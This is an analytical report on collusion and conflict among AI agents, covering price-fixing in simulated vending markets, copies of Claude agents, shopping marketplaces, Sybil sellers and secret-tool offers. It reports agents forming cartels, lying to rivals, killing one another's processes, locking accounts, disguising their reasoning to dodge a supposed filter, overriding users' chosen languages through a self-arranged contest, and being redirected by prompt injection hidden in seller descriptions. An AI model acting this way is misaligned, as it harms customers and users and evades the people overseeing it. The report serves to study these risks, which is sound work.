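The models' limits can look arbitrary. Fable 5 lied and colluded, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that such limits depend less on how harmful an action is than on how easily someone could detect it. Opus 5.5's behaviour would fit this idea, since a price-fixing email is plain evidence of a cartel, while a supplier has no simple way to check what a competitor charges. Training that happened to cover cartels but not negotiation would explain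 the behaviour equally well.

### Few games, a simulated world and a ruthless prompt

Andon Labs acknowledges that five games are little evidence for claims about Fable 5, so it ran 24 more simulations. These still leave some doubt, because if Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally prone to form cartels, a gap as wide as 9 of 12 against 4 of 12 would appear about one time in ten. The evidence for a difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is stronger. Cartels in six of six games and then in none of four would happen by chance only about once in 210 times, but the opponents also changed, so the two sets of games are less comparable than this figure suggests.

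A more serious problem is that the models often identify their environment as a simulation. Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". The agents' behavior might therefore not show what they would be willing to do in a real business, just as bankrupting a friend in a board game doesn't show a willingness to do it in real life.

According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson, the head of Andon Labs, replies that people can tell a video game from real life, while no one has established that AI models can. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provide some evidence on this. Opus 4.8 could distinguish real deployment data from artificial copies of the same tasks 79% of the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. That is well above guessing, but the model would still make many mistakes and could take a real shop for a simulated one.

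Greater awareness of the simulation does not seem to consistently increase collusion either. Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7 at spotting artificial data but colluded less. Opus 5 joined cartels in every game, although it voiced suspicions of being tested less often than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's audit. These comparisons are only suggestive, because a model can have suspicions it doesn't voice and training changed between the models. Awareness sometimes discouraged Opus 4.8 from colluding, because it reasoned that the simulation might include punishments.

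The prompt encourages ruthlessness because it rewards only the bank balance. Opus 4.8 treated its ability to message competitors as permission to fix prices with them. But GPT-5.5 never accepted a cartel in the June games, and Opus 5.5 turned down every opportunity to join one in September, even though the goal was still the highest balance. The prompt alone is therefore not enough to cause collusion, though it may well be necessary. Rerunning the same models with one added sentence that forbids agreements with competitors would show how much of the collusion depends on the wording.

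It would also help to run the games without email. Andon Labs has shown that agents propose cartels, join them and sometimes raise their prices afterwards. But without this comparison, we can't tell how much more the simulated customers paid over the year because the sellers could email each other.

Andon Labs has since moved part of its testing out of simulation. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Sales have been slow so far. One company, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177, and others had sold nothing. The companies offer quite different things, from funeral programmes to translation, so they have had little reason to fix prices with one another.

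## Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents

Most agents in Vending-Bench Arena competed against other companies' models or different versions of their own. Anthropic's August 2026 article on emerging multiagent systems described groups made up entirely of Claude agents, often copies of a single model. Some groups agreed on prices within three rounds. Others, whose agents reasoned just as similarly, jammed the computer system they shared.

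### Price floors by the third round

In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight agents played a Bertrand game, the economists' term for a market like that of the two bottle sellers. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In round 1, one agent told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate "who covers which niches", which would have divided the market among them. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

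Anthropic doesn't report how high the price floors were, how many games it ran, which Claude model played or how often agents broke their agreements. The lack of data on broken agreements matters most with eight sellers, because the temptation to undercut grows with the size of the group and exchanging messages doesn't remove it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Claude agents readily propose and accept price floors, but poor evidence of what buyers would have paid.

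Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see a public board with everyone's listings, and they matched one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but there are at least two other explanations.

The shared price could be the result of competition, which would also bring sellers with equal costs to one price, just above what they paid. Anthropic doesn't give the price, but a high one is plausible, since Claude sellers in Lee's market kept prices up without exchanging messages.

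The prices may also have matched because the agents reasoned identically. Copies with the same costs and the same goal may each arrive at the same price without reacting to one another. Anthropic's description suggests that the agents used the board to match prices, which is evidence against identical reasoning as the full explanation. Hiding the board would be a simple test. If the prices still matched, the agents could not be following one another.

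The answer would affect what a regulator could do. Making prices harder for rivals to see should weaken tacit collusion, but it would not stop copies of the same model from independently arriving at the same high price. Requiring competitors to use different models might, although markets with a mix of models did not reliably have lower prices in Lee's experiment.

### How alike the copies are

Anthropic saw the same conformity in tasks unrelated to prices. Eighteen programming agents gave their branches the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to build something impressive, the agents could have asked one another first, but over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

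In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. One group simply answered. Another was rewarded for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and a third for giving a different one. The table shows how often two partners agreed.

| Reward | Two copies of one model | Two people |
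|---|---|---|
| None for matching or differing | 58% | 14% |
| For the same answer | 72% | 31% |
| For different answers | 27% | 4% |

The copies matched far more often than people in every case, even when matching lost them the reward. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern, but less strongly. The models also adapted to the reward. They said 1 about 6% of the time when asked for any positive number, but 79% of the time when matching was rewarded. Sellers could also find a common price by choosing the most obvious one. This may be why three sellers in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues settled on exactly $2.00.

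However, copies of the same model don't always manage to coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents playing cooperative games often failed to agree on a convention, such as which order to put things in. Two copies with different roles see different prompts, and small differences in wording can lead them to different choices.

Copies could also cooperate because each expects the other to reach the same decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because one player's choice cannot cause the other's. Evidential decision theory treats a player's own choice as evidence of what a similar player will choose, so it recommends cooperating with a close enough copy. This cooperation requires no threat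 of punishment and is possible even in a single round.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested this by telling nine models how similar the other player was. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, less often as similarity rose further, and never at 100%. These rates are rough because each setting had only ten answers.

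Undercutting is harder to prevent this way than defection in their game. Suppose both bottle sellers charge $2.50 and earn $50 each. One considers a cut to $2.49 and believes that the other will make the same cut with probability b. Under the definition of equilibrium that Kundu and colleagues propose, the high price holds for a single day if

50 ≥ 49.50b + 99(1 − b), which means b ≥ 0.99.

The sellers would have to be almost certain that they think alike, because a one-cent price cut costs them very little if both make it but earns a seller a lot if the other doesn't. Believing that they will make the same decision could strengthen a cartel, but in a market like this it probably couldn't replace punishment.

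Evidential reasoning may become more important as models improve. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Claude models favor the evidential answer more often when they have a better grasp of decision theory and when they have longer to think. The company notes that such models might cooperate with one another without interacting. Anthropic does not say, though, whether the agents in the pricing game knew that their rivals were also Claude.

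### From a cartel to a collapse

Similarity among agents makes extreme outcomes more likely, because copies tend to cooperate together or fail together. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk with each other, and they all settled on the same strategy. They then all defected at the same moment, and their total reward collapsed.

A cartel of copies of the same model could collapse because its members reason alike. Suppose four such agents sell bottles at an agreed price of $2.50 and earn $25 a day each. If all four decide to undercut on the same day and charge $2.49, each sells 25 bottles and earns $24.75, instead of the $99 a lone deviator would have earned. They gain nothing, and if they respond with a price war, they also lose the cartel. Four sellers that reasoned differently would be unlikely to choose the same day.

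The shared job queue was a more wasteful failure. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system that could handle only a limited number, and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one job for every 20,500 requests.

An agent that asks more often than the others gets more slots, so each had a reason to speed up. People in the same position might also have flooded the queue, and Anthropic did not compare a group of copies with a mixed group. The agents' similarity probably made the jam worse by leaving none that would settle for asking once a minute, but the incentive alone could have caused much of it.

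*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) found a similar problem in a simpler game. Three or four agents repeatedly chose whether to use a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Groups of larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller ones in 53.8%. Random choices, with a probability matched to the capacity, would have overloaded it in about 26% to 31% of rounds. The groups were tiny, the models were mostly old, and the comparison of sizes was poorly controlled. The random benchmark is still instructive, because agents that all follow the same line of argument overload the resource more often than agents that all follow the same random rule.

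Access to a random number tool might therefore prevent some of these failures. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models in a game that punishes predictable players. In one role, two copies of a model should have agreed half the time. When they reasoned without the tool, they agreed at least 83% of the time, with one exception. The tool brought agreement down to about half for three of the models, but copies of other models still agreed much more often than that.

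Anthropic suggests a different remedy, a central forum where agents can agree on rules for sharing, which could have saved the job queue. But the sellers in the pricing game used that kind of channel to set their price floors, so whoever runs such a forum would need to know whether its members are supposed to be competing.

Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than its test groups did, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. That is probably right for a large open market, but it is less reassuring where one company runs hundreds of copies with nearly the same prompt.

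### Sharing work and spotting lies

Copies of a model can divide work well when their tasks don't depend on one another. When run on Mythos Preview, the 45 agents that searched for security flaws found 266, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately. Much of this gap arose because the group processed about four times as much text and searched more of the code. About half the flaws it found were in parts that the separate agents had not been told to examine. In the parts that both searched, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable for the effort spent.

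Building a fantasy game together was much harder. In groups of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few made it into the game, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by keeping mostly to their own files. This resembled two firms dividing products between them, but it harmed no customers. Only Sonnet 5 both worked in shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Appointing one agent as CEO made little difference.

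An agreement also depends on whether agents can tell when a partner is lying. In another test, an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them carefully. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. An agent that takes such reports at face value would be easily deceived by a seller that proposes a price floor intending to undercut it.

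Trusting the majority can be just as harmful. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent also knew a fact that the others didn't. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36% of the time.

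### Three agents with conflicting orders

Anthropic based one experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of one model were each told to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. At first, none knew about the others. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, though the other agents were only following their own orders. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another's accounts and disguised their own software, sometimes as another agent's. One Mythos Preview agent recognised that a lockout might harm "real colleagues" but weighed that against an endless fight over the program.

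Agents can end up in such a fight without contradictory orders. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that a fault had put agents working on maths problems into the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on requests. They killed one another's processes and launched decoys. Some decided to disguise the words in their reasoning because they wrongly believed that a filter was reading it and shutting them down. Anthropic saw this only once and describes such conflicts as very rare.

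In the experiment, an episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce.

Mythos 5 was less peaceful than that number makes it seem, because some of the truces Anthropic counted were episodes in which one agent first locked out its rivals and later let them back in. An agent that has already won by force is in a good position to dictate the terms. Anthropic concludes that greater capability does not reliably make agents better at settling conflicts and can let them use force sooner.

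Many of the truces were probably what the users would have wanted. The agents apologised in notes they left with the code, removed their hostile software, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. The agents could carry out at most one of the three orders, and it was up to the people who had given the orders to choose which.

### A tournament for ownership

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents made that choice themselves. They agreed to compare the three versions and keep the language of the one that performed best.

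The choice of measure made the contest less neutral than it appeared. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, expected to win on performance and described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that the others would accept as fair but that would favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Go might have won if the agents had compared how quickly each version compiles, and TypeScript might have done well if they had compared how many programmers could maintain the result.

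The losing agents accepted the result and handed over the program, abandoning their instructions. A user who had asked for Go got Rust because the agent had agreed to settle the language by a contest that the user had never approved. Two of the three users would have been disappointed in any case, but if the agents had stopped and asked, the users could have made the decision themselves. The tournament is close to collusion because the agents put their own agreement ahead of their users, though it is hard to say what the losers gained beyond an end to the fighting.

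A cartel also depends on its members keeping an agreement when doing so works against their own goals. The truces in Vending-Bench Arena broke down because agents put their own balances first. Fable 5, which often formed cartels in Andon Labs' simulations, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Fable 5's cartels and Mythos 5's truces may both come from the same skill at finding terms that every party will accept.

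That makes the skill difficult to train safely. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that agents that defer strongly to a group's goals are more likely to collude on a large scale. But training agents to resist exploitation by other agents may commit them so firmly to their current goal that people find them harder to correct. Anderson now considers it important to know how easily an agent will give up its own task for the group's. Anthropic's tournaments offer only a partial answer, because every contestant was a copy of Mythos 5. An agent might be much less willing to concede to a rival that reasons differently, or to one it doesn't expect to concede in return.

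## Marketplaces where agents buy and sell for people

In most of these experiments, a demand formula stood in for the buyers, or the buyers did little besides pay. Other alliances become possible when consumers also send agents to a marketplace and a platform decides which offers those agents see. A buyer's agent could favor a seller at its user's expense. A platform and its sellers could both profit from the weaknesses of shopping agents. A single owner could also pose as a dozen competing shops.

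### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without human approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then exchanged the goods.

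Anthropic ran three more copies of the market at the same time, without real exchanges. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant was equally likely to get Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers than Haiku agents did. The median price was $12. Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

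The participants barely noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. The loss may have been too small to notice. The average participant took part in five or six deals, so the weaker model's worse prices cost about $14 in total.

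Anthropic reports no price agreements or side deals between the agents. This is weak evidence that Claude agents wouldn't make such deals, because these agents had little to gain from them. They were selling more than 500 second-hand items, most of them probably one of a kind, so few sellers competed directly. Anthropic also notes that it did not make the market especially competitive.

One exchange hints at a different kind of alliance, between copies of the same model. An agent whose user had let it buy itself a present chose 19 ping-pong balls, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". If agents gave copies of themselves better prices, their users would bear the cost. A market of only Claude agents can't show whether this happens, because it has no other models' agents to compare with.

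Such favouritism would also be hard to tell from an honest mistake. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, agents traded books for employees at six offices after a five-minute chat about each employee's tastes. When agents ranked two books, their order matched their user's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but concludes that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their users. An employee who ended up with a book they found dull could not have known whether the agent had misjudged their taste or given in too easily.

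*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents traded for 30 days. Then 20 of them switched to a model under test and continued for another week. Under ordinary instructions, all five tested models tried to promise one item to several buyers. When told to exploit other traders, the tested agents raised their average weekly earnings from $20 to $33, mostly by selling items they never had.

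The platform counted a deal as complete only when the agents on both sides confirmed it. Even so, 15% of the deals that the tested sellers agreed to under ordinary instructions were completed although the item was missing or worse than described. Under the hostile instructions the share was 33%, and for GPT-5.4 it was 55%. The buyers' agents had therefore approved deals that harmed their own users, though nothing suggests that they knowingly took part in the fraud.

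### Shopping agents that take the first offer

Sellers have little need to work together if buyers' agents choose badly. Bansal and colleagues simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers looked for a restaurant or a contractor among 300 businesses. A typical customer wanted certain dishes plus live music or outdoor seating, and a purchase had value only if it met every requirement. When the search tool returned the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current agents.

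When the search returned a hundred businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

They also tended to accept the first offer that arrived. Depending on the model, the first of three offers won 60% to 100% of the time, and the third almost never won. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and argue that businesses would gain more from faster replies than from better products. Taking the first of several identical offers does the customer no harm, but it is less clear how much worse an offer could be and still win by arriving first.

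If agents do accept worse offers for the sake of speed, sellers can keep prices high without any agreement, patience or threat of a price war. Suppose that 80 of the 100 people who buy water each day send agents that take the first offer of $2.50 or less, and that the two bottle sellers reply equally fast. Each seller gets 40 of these customers whatever the other charges. It can make a profit of $40 a day at $2.50 even if its rival wins all the remaining buyers, whereas ordinary competition would leave it with almost nothing.

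Businesses could also use their descriptions to try to manipulate customers' agents. Some invented awards or reviews, and some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding commands in text that agents would read, such as orders to choose one restaurant and avoid the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it but sometimes failed against the strongest injection. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often redirected every payment to the manipulator. An agent that follows such commands in effect works for the seller at its user's expense, without having agreed to do so.

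### A platform and its sellers, without any contact

A platform and its sellers can exploit the same weakness in a shopping agent without communicating. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates how this might happen with six sellers, one platform and one shopping agent. The collusion is "vertical" because the platform and the sellers operate at different levels of the market, unlike sellers who compete with each other.

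The platform tries out ways of ranking products and learns that ranking by payment brings in more than ranking by quality, because it earns a commission when the winning seller has paid for prominence. Meanwhile, the sellers try out payments and more persuasive descriptions, with added keywords or a high reference price that makes their own price look low. A seller that pays enough moves to the top of the page, where the agent is more likely to choose it and persuasive text has more effect. Because the platform and the sellers each keep what works, they can exploit the agent's bias without knowing about it.

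The shopping agent is a formula rather than a language model. It gives each product a score:

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses

A product's score gets a bonus of 0.90 for a place in the top three, another 0.40 for first place, 1.20 for a badge such as "Top Pick" and up to 1.50 for a persuasive description. The chance that the agent picks a product is proportional to e raised to that product's score.

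The best product has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, and the worst has a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32. Without bonuses, their scores are almost the same, at −0.012 and −0.066. If the worst product is first and the best is fourth, the worst scores 1.234, and the agent is about 3.5 times as likely to choose it as the best. Affonso measures consumer surplus as quality minus price, so a consumer whose agent chooses the worst product loses 0.12 instead of gaining 0.41.

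| Who learns from experience | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (quality ranking, honest descriptions) | 0.303 | |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Consumers lose more than twice the 17.4% they would lose if the two effects added up, because the platform decides which products get the valuable positions and sellers then use persuasive descriptions to get more out of them. When the platform ranks by quality, persuasive descriptions help consumers slightly. One simple explanation is that persuasive text works best near the top of the page, where the quality ranking has already put the best products. Affonso's explanation is that better sellers have higher margins and can invest more in their descriptions, but descriptions cost nothing in the simulation's profit formula.

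The platform's ranking rule largely determines whether learning by the sellers helps or harms consumers. The sellers' learning still helped consumers when Affonso fixed the weight on payments at two-thirds or less, but it cut consumer surplus by 69% when payments alone decided the ranking. A regulator would therefore do better to examine the platform's ranking rule than thousands of product descriptions.

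However, the 37% figure depends heavily on the baseline, a fair market in which the best product has first place and the badge, so the agent's biases work in the consumer's favour. With the same weights on quality and price but no biases, the agent would choose nearly at random, and consumer surplus would be about 0.14, less than the 0.191 that remains when platform and sellers both exploit the biases. Much of the measured harm therefore arises because the simulated agent gives quality little weight and is no longer steered towards good products. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 10.6.

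The size of the position bias, which alone produces a loss of 29%, is also uncertain. Affonso based the estimate partly on the ACES benchmark, in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly. Bansal and colleagues found almost no preference for the first search result in the same GPT and Gemini models. Their agents could question businesses before buying, so the order of the list may have mattered less. A platform could still exploit the bias towards early offers by deciding whose message arrives first.

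"Collusion" is a doubtful name for this behavior. Affonso says that neither side responds to the other, although the learning programs do see the recent average levels of payment and persuasion. No threat of punishment sustains the arrangement, and the sellers' profits fall, so they would have reason to welcome a ban on paid rankings. The consumer loses in the simulation because two parties exploit the same weak buyer, rather than because they cooperate.

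### One owner behind many sellers

Comparing more sellers protects a buyer only if the sellers are independent. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a used-car market in which one dishonest agent controls up to nine of the twelve sellers, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The agent gives each seller its own name, writing style and reputation, and offers only poor cars that it describes as better ones. When a seller's share of positive reviews falls below 30%, the agent replaces it with a new seller that starts with 80% positive reviews.

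A poor car in this market is worth $5,000, so a buyer who pays $30,000 for one described as good loses $25,000. The buyer can only leave a bad review under a seller name that may soon disappear.

To the buyer, one owner posing as several sellers looks much like a cartel of separate owners, because in both cases fewer of the offers are independent than it seems. Buyers in the simulation see up to five listings at a time. If each seller has one listing and nine of the twelve are fake, all five listings a buyer sees belong to the same owner about one time in six. An agent that checks one price against the other four would then find it normal.

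Fixing prices through false identities is also more stable than doing so through a cartel. If one owner controlled both bottle sellers, it could charge $2.50 at each without the threat of a price war, because undercutting would only take customers from itself. It also wouldn't need to send messages that an investigator could find. Karten and colleagues' dishonest agent lies about quality and doesn't coordinate prices, but it could use the same identities to make a high price look like the going rate.

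The fraud was not very successful. With three fake sellers, the dishonest agent took less than 5% of the sellers' revenue. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, depending on which model the buyers used, even though it controlled three-quarters of the sellers. The buyers avoided much of the danger by buying less. Bids fell from about ten per round to six, no doubt partly because only three honest sellers were left. Telling buyers to check each listing's price and reputation against its description cut the fraudulent share by roughly 30% when half the sellers were fake, but the price check doesn't catch a seller that charges a good car's price for a poor one.

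Sellers in Karten and colleagues' second market undercut one another instead of colluding. Five firms sold the same product for a simulated year, and customers compared three of them at a time. With Gemini 3 Flash, the price cuts continued until 87% of the firms had gone bankrupt, and with GPT-5.4 until 67% had. The survivors then charged about three and a half times their unit cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all the firms survived and charged just under twice their cost.

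The remedy was an instruction to price above cost and not match rivals' price cuts. When all five Gemini firms received it, bankruptcies fell to 7%. The instruction amounted to a price floor for the whole market, which in other circumstances would be the main thing a cartel achieves. It failed when customers could compare all five firms. Each setting had only three runs, so the bankruptcy rates are rough.

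### What live markets reveal

Consumer agents are already in use. Dynamic Business' *Your next customer might be an AI agent with a budget* reports that by November 2026 Meta had launched Muse in Australia with nine partners, including the retailers Kogan and Officeworks. But there is little public data on what such agents pay or how often they deal with other agents. The largest public record comes from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for data and other online services in digital dollars. Each payment appears on a public blockchain.

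Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on one blockchain, Base, between September 2025 and June 2026. They traced the money and found that 21% of the payments were fictitious, because wallets paid themselves or the money never left a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets. Only 15% went to a recipient outside any group that they could identify.

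In one group, a single funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder. Such traffic costs its operator almost nothing, because intermediaries pay the transaction fees. A shopping agent that judged services by their number of payments would have rated this one extremely popular, although one owner was posing as hundreds of customers.

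Some of these groups may be innocent, since a company that holds wallets for many users could leave similar traces. Ling and colleagues do not claim that each group has one owner. The amount of independent trade is therefore very uncertain. At most $20.3 million could not be proved fictitious, but only about $188,000, or roughly $670 a day, could be shown to have reached a service listed in the protocol's public catalogue. The 40 largest recipients also had almost no payers in common. Sellers that don't share customers have little competition to suppress, so a cartel is unlikely here.

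Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, give more recent figures for the same blockchain. In 30-day data collected in early August 2026, they counted 11.6 million payments worth $639,049 in total, or about five and a half cents each. They also counted 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers, but these are wallets, and Ling and colleagues' results show that wallet counts reveal little about the number of owners.

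Jin and colleagues also found 386,665 agents in a public identity registry meant to help agents decide whom to trust. On the network with the most registrations, at least 95% of the identities had no feedback, so an agent there could rarely tell a new honest seller from a fraudster using a new name.

Public payment records do not contain what agents wrote to each other, which offers they turned down or what their users had asked for. Companies may hold this information, but research offers little guidance on what they should keep. Ren and colleagues surveyed research on AI agents that trade financial assets and found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Even with detailed logs, it can be difficult to find the cause of a failure. Ren and colleagues report that on a benchmark of failed runs with several agents, the best method identified the responsible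 agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

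## Agents that are supposed to check one another

Companies also run groups of agents that share an employer and a goal, and that divide up a project or review one another's work. These agents aren't meant to compete, but some of them can still form a coalition at the expense of the person they all serve, as the imagined reviewers in the first section would by trading approvals. Δ, the usual measure of collusion among sellers, doesn't apply here because there are no profits to compare.

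### What a coalition costs its team

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, treat teamwork as a constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls some choices, such as which task it takes, and one formula scores everybody's choices together. In their office setting, the score rises with the number and priority of the tasks that agents take on. It falls with the cost of the work and with every task that two agents both claim. The agents talk for a few rounds and then each commits to a task. If F is the team's score, then

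regret = F(best possible choices) − F(actual choices)

Suppose three agents choose among four tasks, and the penalty for duplicates is so high that sharing a task never improves the team's score. The table shows how many points each agent would add to that score by doing each task.

| Agent | Login bug | Tests | Search page | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
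| C | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The team scores the most, 22 points, if C fixes the login bug, A writes the tests and B builds the search page. But A and B privately agree to take the tasks that earn each of them the most, so A fixes the login bug and B writes the tests. They tell C that the search page is almost finished, so C updates the manual. The team scores 8 + 7 + 1 = 16, a regret of 6. A and B each gain one point, and C loses eight.

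Honest agents that coordinate badly also cause regret, so Nakamura and colleagues calculate a second figure, the coalition advantage, to show who benefits. They first calculate each agent's own regret, which is the most it could have scored by changing only its own choice, minus its actual score. A and B have none, while C has 2 because the search page was still free and worth 3 points. The coalition advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the members' average, which is 2 here. This figure can miss a good deal of harm. If A and B had left the search page to C, the team would still have been 4 points short of its best score, but the coalition advantage would have been zero because C would have had nothing better to switch to.

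The main experiment gave two members of a team a private channel and did not suggest a use for it. Another language model rated the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. Across 19 models, the average rating was 0.51 points higher than for the same teams without the channel, a clear increase. The coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but a result at least that high would occur by chance about a third of the time, and the average increase was not distinguishable from zero. When Nakamura and colleagues told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models.

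Even the increase in collusive talk is modest evidence. One of the rating scales gave 2 points for coordination that "could be normal cooperation". A message that the paper presents as unprompted collusion includes the line "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" A private channel also gives two agents more room to talk, whether or not anyone else can read it. GPT-4.1-mini gained a clear advantage in a longer test of 50 runs, but the researchers had picked it for this test because its effect looked large in the first one.

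Some agents planned to collude but did not, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Two Kimi K2 agents told to form a coalition gained little from it, even when they chose first and better tasks were available. This looks more like incompetence than reluctance. When colluders tried to steer the others by claiming authority, their own regret also sometimes more than doubled, because both went for the same attractive task. A monitor that reads only messages would therefore raise many false alarms about harm, at least with these models. Each team made only one decision, so agents that failed had no chance to improve.

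### Offers that agents could refuse

Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a private channel, while Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, let agents choose whether to accept a secret tool. The agents were competitors, mostly in Liar's Bar, a four-player card game in which players put cards face down and claim what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. The tool was either a private channel with one other player or a strategic hint that only the two of them would see. In the basic version, the offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others. An agent lost nothing by refusing, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

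Ten of the twelve models in the main study accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused, but they often accepted when a neutral description left out the unfairness and kept the tool private. Four newer models showed the same sensitivity to wording.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral description | Hint, described as unfair | Hint, neutral description |
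|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Opus 5, which had joined cartels in all six July games of Vending-Bench Arena, took the unfair channel every time but never the unfair hint. No obvious principle explains the difference. When the offer itself raised ethical concerns, acceptance fell to 16% or less among the larger models in the main study. A real conspirator would be unlikely to mention such concerns, so the results for neutrally worded offers are probably a better guide to what agents would accept.

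However, accepting a neutral offer in a bluffing game is not clearly wrong. The basic offer came from the game's designer, so an agent could assume the channel was part of the rules. When Zeng and Rudzicz left the designer out of the offer, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 52%, though the rates for most other models hardly changed.

Whether an alliance formed also depended on the choice of partner. When GPT-4.1 accepted a hint offer, it picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's attempts led to an alliance.

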